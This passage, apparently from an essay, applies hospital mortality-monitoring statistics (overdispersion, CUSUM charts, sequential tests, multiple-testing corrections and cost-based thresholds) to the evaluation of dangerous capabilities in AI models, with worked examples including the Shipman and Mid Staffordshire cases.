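Hospital regulators can estimate φ and τ from more than 100 trusts, but an AI evaluator might have only one current model from each of six developers. If the six models' scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread would be about 1.9 to 7.4 points, even before allowing for sampling error. With 168 models, it would be 2.7 to 3.4 points. In the worked example, the 16% score remains an alert only if τ is no more than about 2.1 points, so six models would be too few to determine whether it does.

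An outlier is also harder to detect in a small group, because its own score inflates φ more. Since φ is an average of squared Z-scores, a single model with a score of z adds z²/I to it. Without Winsorizing, that model's adjusted Z-score can therefore never exceed √I. With six models the maximum is 2.4, so no result could reach an alarm line at 3. Winsorizing 10% at each end doesn't help, because 10% of six is less than one model. The evaluator would have to Winsorize one model at each end, or estimate φ from the other five.

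But it would be a mistake to base τ on differences between models, even with hundreds of models, because those are mostly differences in ability, which the evaluation is supposed to detect. For hospitals, Spiegelhalter and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept some spread when the standard is average performance, because the aim is to find outliers. That reasoning doesn't apply when the standard is a fixed capability threshold.

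A better approach for AI would be to estimate τ by repeating the evaluation on one model with new samples of tasks, different graders and new random seeds. This measures the unreliability of the test and doesn't require data from other developers. Results from older models could give a starting estimate, provided the evaluator separates variation in the test from differences in the models' ability.

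Variation between prompts and tools mostly shouldn't widen the limits either. If a model succeeds 10% of the time with basic tools and 30% with better ones, an attacker would use the better ones, so an average of 20% with a large τ doesn't describe how the model would perform in an attack. The evaluator should use the strongest setup available, then run it again on new tasks, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

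### When the allowance hides a real problem

*Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much wide limits can miss. The study analysed about 760,000 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years and compared each unit's yearly deaths with 99.8% limits widened for overdispersion. Only 4 of the 877 yearly results were above the upper limit.

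They then excluded the outliers and measured how much the remaining results differed. For two patients with the same predicted risk, admitted in the same year to two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically about 1.2 times as high at the worse unit as at the better one. Even among results inside the much narrower 95% limits, the ratio was 1.13. Some units had high death rates year after year without ever crossing the widened limits.

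These differences were too persistent to be chance, but they may not all reflect quality of care. The risk model leaves out some important facts, such as where in the brain a stroke occurred, so some units may have had sicker patients than it predicted.

Sheila Bird, a statistician at the Medical Research Council, objected more broadly to Spiegelhalter and colleagues' paper, arguing that regulators should try to reduce overdispersion, not accept it as a nuisance. She asked how much they considered acceptable in each specialty. Spiegelhalter and colleagues agreed that the causes of the variation, and whether it was shrinking, needed more research. Bird's question matters even more for AI, because a developer that chooses its own τ can cancel an alert by claiming that its test is noisy.

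A developer could limit this by fixing τ before testing and publishing the result with and without the allowance, as the SHMI specification does with its two sets of limits. It could also report how large τ would have to be for the alert to disappear, which is 2.1 points in the worked example. Outsiders could then judge whether the test is really that unreliable.

The same allowance should apply when a developer tries to show that a model is safe. Without overdispersion, 12 successes in 200 trials (6%) are just few enough to show a rate below 10%. With a τ of 3 points, the model would need about 7 or fewer, so a developer that dismisses a score of 16% as noise can't treat a score of 6% as proof of safety.

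## Repeated testing over time and across many evaluations

If a model is exactly at the standard on every evaluation, an alert line 2 standard errors above the standard gives each test a 2.5% chance of a false alert. If a developer runs 20 independent evaluations, the chance of at least one false alert is 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰), and repeating all 20 at five checkpoints (saved versions of the model during training) raises it to 92%. Errors in related evaluations tend to be correlated, which makes a batch more likely to have no false alerts, but the expected number is still 2.5 per 100 tests.

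Repeated testing also helps because several results that are each too weak to act on can be convincing together. A method that evaluates each result separately does not use this combined evidence.

### Adding up evidence over time

The CUSUM chart, which the Imperial team uses for its monthly monitoring, compares two explanations of each new Z-score. Under one, the hospital is at the standard, so z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Under the other, the hospital is worse by δ standard errors, so z varies around δ. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities measures how strongly the result favours the second explanation. For the bell curve it is δz − δ²/2, or δ(z − δ/2). The chart adds up these amounts, but never lets the total fall below zero:

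L(t) = max{0, L(t−1) + δ(z − δ/2)}

Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted this industrial method to surgery, where patients differ in risk far more than factory parts do. The English regulator's own scan used δ = 2, so each result changes the total by twice the amount by which z exceeds 1. With the commonly suggested lines of 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm, four results could go like this:

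| Z-score | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2.2 | +2.4 | 5.0 |

The fourth result brings the total to the alarm line, although no single result passes 3 standard errors.

Without the floor at zero, a hospital's good quarters could delay the alarm if it later became worse. Suppose it has ten good quarters with a Z-score of −0.5, each adding −3 to the total, and then becomes much worse, with a Z-score of 2.5 every quarter, each adding +3. With the floor, the total passes the alarm line in the second bad quarter, but without it the total would start from −30 and pass the line only in the twelfth.

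δ determines which problems the chart can detect. A result adds to the total only if it is more than half of δ, so a hospital with a Z-score of 0.9 in every quarter would never raise the total on a chart with δ = 2. With δ = 1, the total would reach 5 in the thirteenth quarter. Smaller values suit slow, persistent problems. When δ is above about 3, a chart of single results works just as well.

### How long a chart runs before it signals

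Any chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm, so it makes little sense to ask for the probability of one without stating a period. Analysts often use the average run length instead, which is the average number of results before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. These are approximate values for an alarm line at 3 standard errors on single results and for a CUSUM with δ = 2 and an alarm line at 5:

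| True position above the standard | Single results | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard errors | 740 | 700 |
| 1 | 44 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The two methods give false alarms about equally often, but the CUSUM takes less than a third as long to find a moderate problem. They take almost the same time to find a large one. The comparison is fair only because the false alarm rates match. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) likewise set four kinds of chart to the same long-term false signal rate before comparing them in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*.

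The alternative is to fix the probability of a false alarm over a stated period, as the Imperial team does by setting it at 0.1% over 12 months. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, studied charts built this way, with a separate chart for each hospital and indicator because the number of patients and the normal failure rate both affect how a chart behaves. A single alarm threshold for all hospitals would give small and large hospitals different false alarm rates.

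AI researchers have started to use the same measures. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to AI agents while they work, to flag runs that are likely to fail. It kept false alarms at the chosen rate and generally flagged failing runs earlier than the alternatives. Using a verifier's raw scores did not reliably control false alarms.

### A hospital's own past and its peers

A CUSUM needs a standard, which for a hospital trust can be its own past results or the results of other trusts. A trust that has always been poor looks normal against its own past, and a decline shared by all trusts doesn't show up when they are compared with each other. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore describe charts for both comparisons, and a third that tests whether a trust is worse than the level considered "just tolerable", 2 standard deviations above the average trust.

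They applied all three to deaths after a stroke at the Mid Staffordshire trust, one of 147 trusts with data for the 12 quarters from April 2005 to March 2008. Deaths were about as expected at first and rose from the tenth quarter, July to September 2007. The chart against the trust's own past and the chart against its peers would both have given an alert in that quarter and an alarm in the twelfth, January to March 2008. The regulator opened its investigation of the trust in March 2008, after alerts for various conditions.

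Two of the quarterly results were also outside the 99.8% limits of an ordinary funnel plot, so this rise was steep enough for simpler methods to detect. A single result just over 3 standard errors above the standard adds a little over 4 to the CUSUM, which is enough for an alert but not an alarm. The example is also retrospective, because the trust was already known to have failed when it was chosen. The chart can't show how many sound trusts would have looked similar.

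### Harold Shipman and the blameless doctors

According to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004), a form of CUSUM could in theory have detected the murderous family doctor Harold Shipman at the end of 1985. That was 13 years before his arrest and just before he killed the 65th victim identified by the public inquiry. But the data needed to monitor individual doctors' death rates were available only from 1993, and nobody was routinely analysing them.

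The date of an alarm also depends on choices that look obvious only in hindsight. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, found that an alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and whom they compared Shipman with. An alarm in 1997 would have been too late to save most of his victims.

The value of δ matters here too. Thomas reports in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* that Shipman had about ten more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s, an average Z-score of 1.7, and nearly 40 more by 1998, a score of 6.6. A steady score of 1.7 adds 1.4 a year to a chart with δ = 2, which passes an alarm line at 5 in the fourth year. The same score adds nothing to a chart with δ = 4, because 1.7 is less than half of 4. A score of 6.6 would set off an alarm on almost any chart.

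*Following Shipman* (2003) describes a pilot study that Imperial College ran for the Shipman Inquiry, using death rates among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five areas of England from 1993 to 1999. The researchers chose alarm lines that allowed for the number of doctors, and widened them to allow for differences between patients that the data didn't record. When set to detect an increase of 2 standard deviations, the charts flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. When set to detect an increase of 4, they flagged 12, again including Shipman. At the same rates, the charts would flag about 880 and 320 of the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales.

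Five of the 11 doctors worked in West Sussex, and Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) describe a slow and expensive follow-up of them in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*. After adjustment for age and sex, their patients died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the local rate. Death rates were higher for doctors with a larger share of their patients' deaths in nursing homes (a correlation of 0.95, though from only five doctors). Two experienced doctors reviewed the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care, although in 39 cases the notes had too little information for either reviewer to say that they would have signed the death certificate.

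These five alarms wrongly cast suspicion on the doctors, but the high death rates were not due to chance. A stricter allowance for multiple testing would therefore have removed the alarms only by making the charts less sensitive for every doctor, including Shipman. The charts lacked a record of which patients lived in nursing homes.

### Stopping a test early

Checking results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alert even within one evaluation. If evaluators check five times as trials accumulate, and stop as soon as the score is 2 standard errors above the standard, that chance rises from 2.5% to about 7%. If they keep adding trials and checking without limit, a false alert is eventually certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

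The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, makes early stopping legitimate by setting the stopping lines in advance. It adds up log-likelihood ratios as a CUSUM does, but it has no floor, and it ends when the total reaches either an upper or a lower line. (A CUSUM is in effect a series of these tests that starts again whenever the total would fall below zero.)

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's success rate is below 10%, with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true rate is 10% and an 80% chance of clearing one whose true rate is 5%. Each failed trial adds ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054, to a running total, and each success subtracts ln 2, or 0.69. The developer clears the model if the total reaches ln(0.8/0.05), about 2.77, and gives up if it falls to ln(0.2/0.95), about −1.56. The developer would therefore clear a model that fails its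 first 52 trials, and give up on one that succeeds in three of its first 12.

An equivalent fixed-length test would need about 180 trials. The sequential test needs about 125 on average if the true rate is 5%, and about 80 if it is 10%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a saving of up to 40% with this sequential test. Individual runs can still take longer than the fixed-length test. The tasks also have to be in random order, because a developer that started with the hardest ones would see a series of failures and stop before reaching the tasks the model can do.

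The savings can be larger in ordinary benchmarking. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) cut computing costs by 80% in one example from a leaderboard of models that process images and text, accepting a confidence interval 2.5 points wide. Estimating a leaderboard score requires less certainty than ruling out a rare ability, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities may save less.

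Wald's test assumes that the evaluator sticks to a plan. Red-teamers, who probe a model for weaknesses, seldom do, because they choose what to try next based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each trial against the claim being tested, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. If it is true, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, whatever the auditor chooses to test and whenever the auditor stops. A stake of 20 is therefore evidence against the claim at the 5% level.

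They use these bets to find groups of inputs on which a system performs badly, but the same bets could test a claim that a model succeeds at no more than 10% of any important class of hacking tasks. In some of their experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. A failed search certifies the system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found any weakness that existed, and a weak red team can't give that assurance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, shows that tests which allow unrestricted monitoring detect a real effect less often than a test planned for one fixed sample size.

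### Many charts at once

The English regulator's scan covered about 1,200 patient groups at 160 trusts, which makes nearly 200,000 possible charts. One chart with an alarm line at 5 gives a false alarm about once in 700 quarters, or 175 years. At that rate, 200,000 charts would give nearly 300 false alarms every quarter.

One response is to limit the chance of getting any false alarms across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable chance by the number of tests and using the result as the p-value threshold for each test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the standard holds. Billett and colleagues applied the correction when comparing eight features of their patients' records. With an overall limit of 5%, each comparison needed a p-value of at most 0.05/8, or about 0.006.

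The Simes test is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own line: 0.05/m for the smallest of m values, 2 × 0.05/m for the next, and so on. In this invented example, a developer has run five evaluations:

| Evaluation | p-value | Bonferroni line | Simes line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
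| D | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

No evaluation crosses the Bonferroni line. B, C and D cross their Simes lines, so we can conclude from the Simes test that the model is above the standard on at least one of the five, but not which one. According to *Valid test for multi-arm trials with generalized linear models under covariate-adaptive randomization* (2026), the test is valid if the results are independent or positively dependent, meaning roughly that they tend to rise and fall together. Positive dependence is plausible for evaluations of one model, because general ability helps with most tasks.

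The other response is to accept some false alarms and limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of signals that are false. HealthGrades, a US hospital rating scheme, gave about 10% to 15% of hospitals one star for being significantly worse than expected. Its limits were loose enough that 5% of average hospitals would have got one star by chance, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimate that between a third and a half of the one-star ratings were false.

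The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control this rate. It also uses the Simes lines, but it finds the last evaluation whose p-value is below its line, here D, and flags it along with all those above it. At a false discovery rate of 5%, it would flag A, B, C and D. If the other three had been unremarkable, D's p-value of 0.030 would not have been low enough to flag it.

Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't always detect many more real effects than the Bonferroni correction. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulated 20,000 school studies with 20 outcomes each, three of which had truly improved. Without correction, each real improvement had an 81% chance of detection, so a study would detect 2.4 of the three on average, along with nearly one false positive. Bonferroni detected about 1.3, and Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, detected about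 1.5.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues argue that hospital surveillance should control the false discovery rate rather than try to avoid every false alarm, because with so many charts some hospitals will surely have real problems. However, this procedure makes one trust's threshold depend on all the other trusts' results and change from quarter to quarter, which they found hard to justify to a general audience. In their experience, keeping the false discovery rate below 10% generally led to a threshold near p = 0.001, so the regulator fixed it there.

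If all 200,000 charts had been active, about 200 would have been above that threshold by chance at any time. But the scan produced about 30 alerts a quarter, probably in part because analysts merged many of the smaller patient groups. The 10% covers only alerts that arise by chance. The calculation treats an alert caused by poor coding as a true discovery, so the 10% is a poor guide to how often an alert meant bad care.

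### Combining related tests

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to merge them. When the regulator was choosing which trusts to inspect in 2007–08, it had more than 1,700 items of data and combined the relevant ones into a single score for each standard of care. For n Z-scores in which every pair has correlation c, the combined score is

Z = (z₁ + … + zₙ) / √(n + n(n − 1)c)

Suppose a model scores 1.8 on each of three biology tests, just below the alert line. If the tests are independent, the combined score is 3.1, which triggers an alarm. If the correlation between tests is 0.5, the combined score is 2.2, which triggers only an alert. If the tests are copies of each other, the combined score stays at 1.8 because the second and third tests add no information.

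Simple averages also give too much influence to anything measured by several tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism of averaging AI safety benchmarks. The regulator corrected for this problem by weighting each item by 1 divided by the sum of its correlations with all the items, including itself. Three copies of one test then get a weight of a third each and together count as one test.

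Combining scores makes a small increase across many tests easier to detect, but a large increase in one test harder. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest capping each Z-score at 3 before combining, so that one odd indicator can't dominate. Suppose a model scores 8 on one of ten independent tests and 0 on the other nine. The combined score is 2.5 without the cap, which triggers only an alert, and 0.9 with it, which triggers nothing. The cap may be a sensible protection against bad data in hospital monitoring, but an AI developer may be looking for a single extreme ability. It therefore makes sense to combine tests of the same ability but not to average cyber results with biology results.

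### Checkpoints, successive models and risk areas

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that developers can't run evaluations constantly. Shorter tests would make it more practical to test individual checkpoints, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes shortening several safety benchmarks by 97% to 99%. A developer could then screen every checkpoint with a short test and add up the results with a CUSUM.

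Such a chart should use the fixed alert threshold as its standard, because a comparison with the model's own past would signal constantly. With a standard of 10% and 200 trials per checkpoint, the four Z-scores in the CUSUM example correspond to success rates of about 11%, 13%, 14% and 15%. The chart would raise an alarm at the fourth checkpoint.

But the developer can also run 800 trials on the fourth checkpoint, where a success rate of 14.7% would be 4.4 standard errors above the standard. This is better evidence than the CUSUM because it comes entirely from the current model, not from weaker versions earlier in training. The CUSUM is most useful when trials are too expensive to repeat, or when the developer can't control how quickly evidence arrives, as with reports of misuse after release.

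Reusing the same tasks at every checkpoint can also make a CUSUM unreliable, because the method assumes that chance errors are independent. Suppose the tasks happen to suit a harmless model, so that it scores 1.5 standard errors too high every time. Each checkpoint adds 1 to the total, and the chart raises an alarm at the fifth because it has counted the same chance error five times. The developer should use new tasks at each checkpoint or allow for the shared error, as with overdispersion.

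Tests change from one model to the next, as *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes. When a test is replaced, the chart has to start again from zero unless the developer runs some of the same models on both the old and new tests. A developer could therefore unintentionally erase a series of weak warnings by replacing the test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, recommends dividing effort between tests near the current limit of ability and tests for more severe dangers, so that monitoring never falls too far behind. Having the harder tests ready early would also make it easier to run the same models on both tests.

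Developers usually assess several risk areas, such as biology, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Whether they need to correct for the number of areas depends on how they use the results. If any alert leads to action, testing more areas produces more false alerts. But if a developer releases a model only after ruling out danger in every area, testing more areas doesn't make it easier to release a dangerous model. A model that is dangerous in cyber has to pass the cyber test, and if that test wrongly passes such models 5% of the time, adding four other tests can't raise that figure. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) makes the same point about commercial experiments in which a new product has to pass every safety check.

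A safe model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests passes all five only 33% of the time. A correction for multiple testing is needed when each rule-out has its own consequences, for example if clearing a model in biology is enough to remove the biology safeguards. If a model is dangerous in all five areas, the chance of at least one false rule-out is 23%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities at once. A developer that makes up to five independent attempts at one rule-out, stopping when it passes, has the same 23% chance of falsely ruling out a dangerous capability.

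### Reruns after a bad result

Developers often have good reasons to repeat an evaluation after an alarming score. The grading software may have failed, or the model may have found the answers online. But faults can also make scores too low, and a developer that repeats evaluations only after alarming scores will correct the scores that are too high but not those that are too low.

With 200 trials and a standard of 10%, a model whose true rate is 15% crosses the alert line 61% of the time. If the developer reruns the evaluation after every alert and keeps only the new score, the probability that the model ends with an alert falls to 37% (0.61²). A second rerun under the same rule lowers it to 23%, so the developer misses more than three-quarters of such models even though the published alert line is unchanged.

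Combining the original trials with the new ones, instead of replacing them, would keep the detection rate at about 60%. A larger rerun would also keep it there, because with 800 new trials this model would cross the alert line again 99% of the time, while a model at the standard would usually be cleared. The developer should throw out the first result only if it finds a fault that would also have led it to throw out a low score. It could check this by examining a random sample of the low scores just as carefully.

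The betting method of Zhou and colleagues suits reruns well because the auditor can decide to continue after seeing the results. The stake carries over from the first run to the second. A rerun can reduce the evidence from the first run but can't erase it, provided the developer doesn't start again with a fresh stake.

### Strict correction and rare catastrophic signals

In the discussion of Spiegelhalter and colleagues' paper, Ian Hunt objected that it didn't mention the main problem with running so many tests, which is that the power to find real problems typically "plummets" as the number of tests grows. He doubted that the methods could identify moderate or developing cases. The objection is even more serious for AI, where one missed capability could matter more than many false alarms.

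The table shows the effect of a Bonferroni correction that keeps the chance of any false alert at 2.5%. The third column gives the chance of detecting a model whose true rate is 3 standard errors above the standard. The last column gives the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given excess, relative to the number needed with a single test.

| Number of tests | Alert line (standard errors) | Chance of detection | Relative number of trials |
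|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 85% | 1 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 49% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 32% | 2.4 |
| 200,000 | 5.2 | 2% | 4.6 |

Hunt is right about hospitals, but AI evaluators can often make up for a stricter threshold by running more trials. Correcting for 100 tests without losing power takes less than two and a half times as many trials as using the uncorrected threshold. This is a serious burden when each trial takes an expert or an AI agent many hours, but it is usually practical for automated tests.

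Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't solve Hunt's problem, because it is more lenient than Bonferroni only when several results are high at once. If a model has one dangerous ability and is otherwise ordinary, the p-value for that ability still has to fall below the first Simes threshold, which is the same as the Bonferroni threshold.

A developer can instead divide the acceptable error unequally. Out of a total of 2.5% for 100 tests, it could give 2% to the test for the most dangerous ability and split the remaining 0.5% equally among the other 99. In the table's example, the chance of detecting the most dangerous ability would then be 83%, almost as high as with no correction. The chance of detecting each of the others would fall to 19%, so this works only if the developer knows in advance which ability to worry about.

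A better general solution is to leave alerts uncorrected for multiple testing and be strict about alarms. Spiegelhalter and colleagues similarly distinguish an exploratory stage, which uses statistics to flag results that may be interesting, from a confirmatory stage, which follows careful checks of the data. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests with the alert line at 2 standard errors, repeats each test that triggers an alert with an equal number of new trials, and raises an alarm if the second result also crosses the line. The chance of any false alarm is about 6%, and the chance of detecting the model in the table is 72%, compared with 32% under Bonferroni. This procedure is close to the selective rerun that hides real capabilities, but the developer sets the rule in advance, keeps the alert on record whatever the second result is, and can make the second run larger to miss fewer real signals.

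Correction for multiple testing matters for scores that a harmless model could also get. Astra's working attack on a widely used browser needed no correction, however many other evaluations OpenAI had run, because a model without the ability doesn't produce a working attack by chance. According to Kaur, if the harm rate in question is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. At low enough rates, the single observation provides more. A developer looking for rare abilities should therefore treat one verified success as a reason to act, even if the average score is well within the limits.

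## Where to set the threshold: costs, base rates and the record of hospital alarms

After correcting for chance, extra variation and repeated testing, an evaluator can predict how often a given threshold will produce false alarms, but must still decide how many are worth accepting to catch one more real danger. Spiegelhalter (2013), in the BMJ, gives an example of how much this decision matters. Under the official English indicator's own definition, 11 of 142 trusts (8%) had unusually high death rates, but applying the definition that goes with the HSMR to the same figures would have raised that to 29 trusts (20%). Spiegelhalter found 8% somewhat more plausible, a judgement about how many hospitals are likely to have a problem.

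### When acting costs less than waiting

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the evaluator knows. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed one. Acting costs (1 − p)F on average, because the cost is wasted only if the model is harmless. Waiting costs pM on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm (M) is 50 times as bad as a false one (F), the developer should act whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. M should include only the harm that acting would prevent, so if the safeguards would stop only half of that harm, M falls to 25 times F and the threshold rises to about 4%.

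Unlike a p-value, this p depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and the test raises an alarm for 80% of them and for 2.5% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models, 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and about 24 of the 950 harmless ones would raise an alarm, so 63% of alarms would be true. With the same test, 24% of alarms would be true if only 1% of models were dangerous, and 89% would be true if 20% were.

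Even 24% is far above 2%, so a developer with these costs should act on every alarm, and also on many scores that raise no alarm. Suppose every harmless model is exactly at the standard and every dangerous one is 2.8 standard errors above it, the distance that gives 80% detection. With a base rate of 5%, a model that scores 1.9 standard errors above the standard, just short of the alert line, has an 18% chance of being dangerous.

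The line that minimises the average cost is at

z = δ/2 + ln[(F/M) × (1 − b)/b] / δ

where b is the base rate and δ is the distance of dangerous models above the standard. With b = 5% and δ = 2.8, it moves a long way as the costs change:

| Cost of a missed alarm, relative to a false one | Best line (standard errors) | False alarms per 1,000 models | Missed dangerous models per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
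| 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 49 | 6 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 139 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 481 | 0.1 |

In this example, the customary line at 2 standard errors is best if a missed alarm is about four times as bad as a false one. The customary line at 3 is best only if a *false* alarm is about five times as bad as a missed one. A developer who copies the 3 from a hospital chart in effect adopts that second ratio, which few people would defend for a model that could enable severe harm.

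Running more trials helps more than any choice of line. With four times as many trials, δ doubles to 5.6 and the best line for a cost ratio of 50 moves up to 2.6. The developer then gets about 4 false alarms per 1,000 models tested instead of 139, and misses fewer than one dangerous model per 10,000 tested.

Real models don't fall neatly into two groups, and the base rate for AI is close to a guess. A hospital regulator can check how many of hundreds of investigated alerts were justified, but AI developers have only a few confirmed cases. Since each generation of models is more capable than the last, a rate based on past models will probably be too low for the next one.

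### How often hospital alerts led to anything

English regulators recorded what followed their alerts. They pursued 42 of 85 alerts in 2007–08, and reported that about 30% of the mortality alerts they handled in 2009–10 led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought the 30% figure was notable. Greg Phillpotts, commenting on their paper, replied that no percentage is notable until we know how many alerts were false and how many problems the system missed.

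If every improvement plan reflected a real problem, a rate of 30% would justify investigating under the decision rule whenever missing a problem is more than about 2.3 times as bad as investigating needlessly. But an improvement plan is weak evidence of a problem, because most large hospitals could find something to improve if they looked.

The regulator's inspections compared high-risk trusts with trusts chosen at random. Each trust declared which national standards it met. Analysts checked the declarations against other data, and inspectors visited the 10% of trusts whose declarations looked most suspicious, plus a random sample of the rest. In 2006 inspectors overturned 26% of the declarations they checked at the high-risk trusts and 13% at the random ones. Using the data to choose trusts therefore doubled the chance of finding a problem, but inspectors would probably have found half as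 many problems by choosing trusts at random.

The statistician Sheila Bird doubted that even the doubling was impressive. On high-risk visits, inspectors also chose the standards with the highest risk estimates, while on random visits they chose standards at random, so the gap partly reflects which standards they checked within each trust. She also calculated that if problems rose in proportion to the number of warning flags, and trusts had five flags on average, the top tenth of trusts would have about twice as many problems as the rest.

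A later system, the regulator's Intelligent Monitoring tool, did worse. It combined about 150 indicators into one score per trust, and a single score, like a yearly death total, can hide a bad department. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* cites a study of all 103 inspections in the tool's first two years, which concluded that the tool could not predict their results.

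### Whether deaths fell after an alert

*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* is the most direct attempt to test whether the Imperial alerts helped. The system generated 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013, and the team sent 203 of them. After dropping repeats and trusts that had closed or merged, the researchers followed 172 alerts at 93 trusts. For each alert, they measured the ratio of observed to expected deaths in the patient group that had triggered it, from 12 months before the alert to 23 months after. They allowed nine months for the alert letter to arrive and the hospital to investigate and make changes.

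The ratio rose by about 5% a month before the alert, fell by 61% over the nine months after it, and then declined slowly. Within 18 months of the alert, deaths were on average back to the expected level.

This looks like a great success, but the timing is wrong. These are the average monthly deaths in the affected patient groups:

| Period | Observed | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 months before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
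| Last 3 months up to the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| First 3 months after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| 10 to 12 months after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |
| Last 2 months of the study | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.06 |

Most of the fall came in the first three months, before a typical hospital had received its letter. The ratio also fell back almost exactly to its level a year before the alert.

Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because any system that picks out extreme results will seem to improve them even if it has no effect. Suppose 1,000 equally sound units each expect ten deaths a year. In a given year, about 27 of them will have 17 or more deaths by chance, with an average of 18. The next year those units will average about ten, a fall of about 45%, even if nobody has done anything.

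The researchers estimated that chance alone could explain 49 of the 255 alerts, or 19%. They multiplied 135 trusts by 122 patient groups by a false alarm rate of 0.1% a year, over three years. They thought the true share might be higher, because the calculation assumes that all trusts have the same underlying death rate. Regression to the mean can also affect real alerts, since a unit with a genuine problem is most likely to cross the threshold when it is also unlucky.

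Visits to some of the hospitals suggested another explanation, that they watched their own figures and acted before the letter came. In that case, monitoring helped even if the letters didn't. Most trusts also seem to have changed some of their data after an alert for heart attacks or sepsis, but the changes raised the ratio slightly, so they can't account for the fall. The slow decline from 1.29 to 1.06 is the part of the fall that best fits the timing of the letters and investigations, but the evidence for it is the weakest, because the downward trend after the first nine months was not statistically significant.

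The study had no control group. The researchers argued that neither other trusts nor other patient groups at the same trust would have made a good one, and called for simulations to estimate how much of the fall could be expected by chance. A regulator could measure the letters' effect more reliably by delaying a random half of them, though holding back a warning about deaths would be hard to justify. AI developers will face the same problem when they judge whether their responses to alarms worked. If a developer adds a safeguard after an unusually bad test result and the next result is better, some of the improvement would probably have happened without the safeguard.

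### The case against death rates as a screening test

Some researchers think hospital-wide death rates should not trigger investigations. They argue that most hospital deaths are unavoidable and obscure differences in the number of avoidable ones. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, put the avoidable share at about one death in 20. At that share, a hospital with twice as many avoidable deaths as average would have only 5% more deaths in total, and an HSMR of 105 instead of 100. They also cite a systematic review that found very little correlation between standardised death rates and measured quality of care.

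A few assumptions are enough to estimate how much a high ratio reveals about preventable deaths. Suppose 6% of deaths are preventable and rates of preventable death vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 40% of their average. This variation alone would give total death rates a standard deviation of about 2.4% of their average (0.06 × 40%). Suppose also that the actual standard deviation of total death rates is 20% of their average and that risk adjustment removes 80% of the variance. The remaining standard deviation is about 8.9% (20% × √0.2). Preventable deaths then account for only about 7% of the variance in adjusted death rates, or (2.4/8.9)².

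If a regulator flags the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest hospital standardised mortality ratios (HSMRs), no more than about 9% of those hospitals will be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. The test will also miss about 91% of the worst hospitals. If 15% of deaths were preventable, about 30% of the alarms would be right. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* cites a modelling study by Girling and colleagues as evidence that the HSMR is a poor guide to preventable deaths when fewer than 15% of deaths are preventable.

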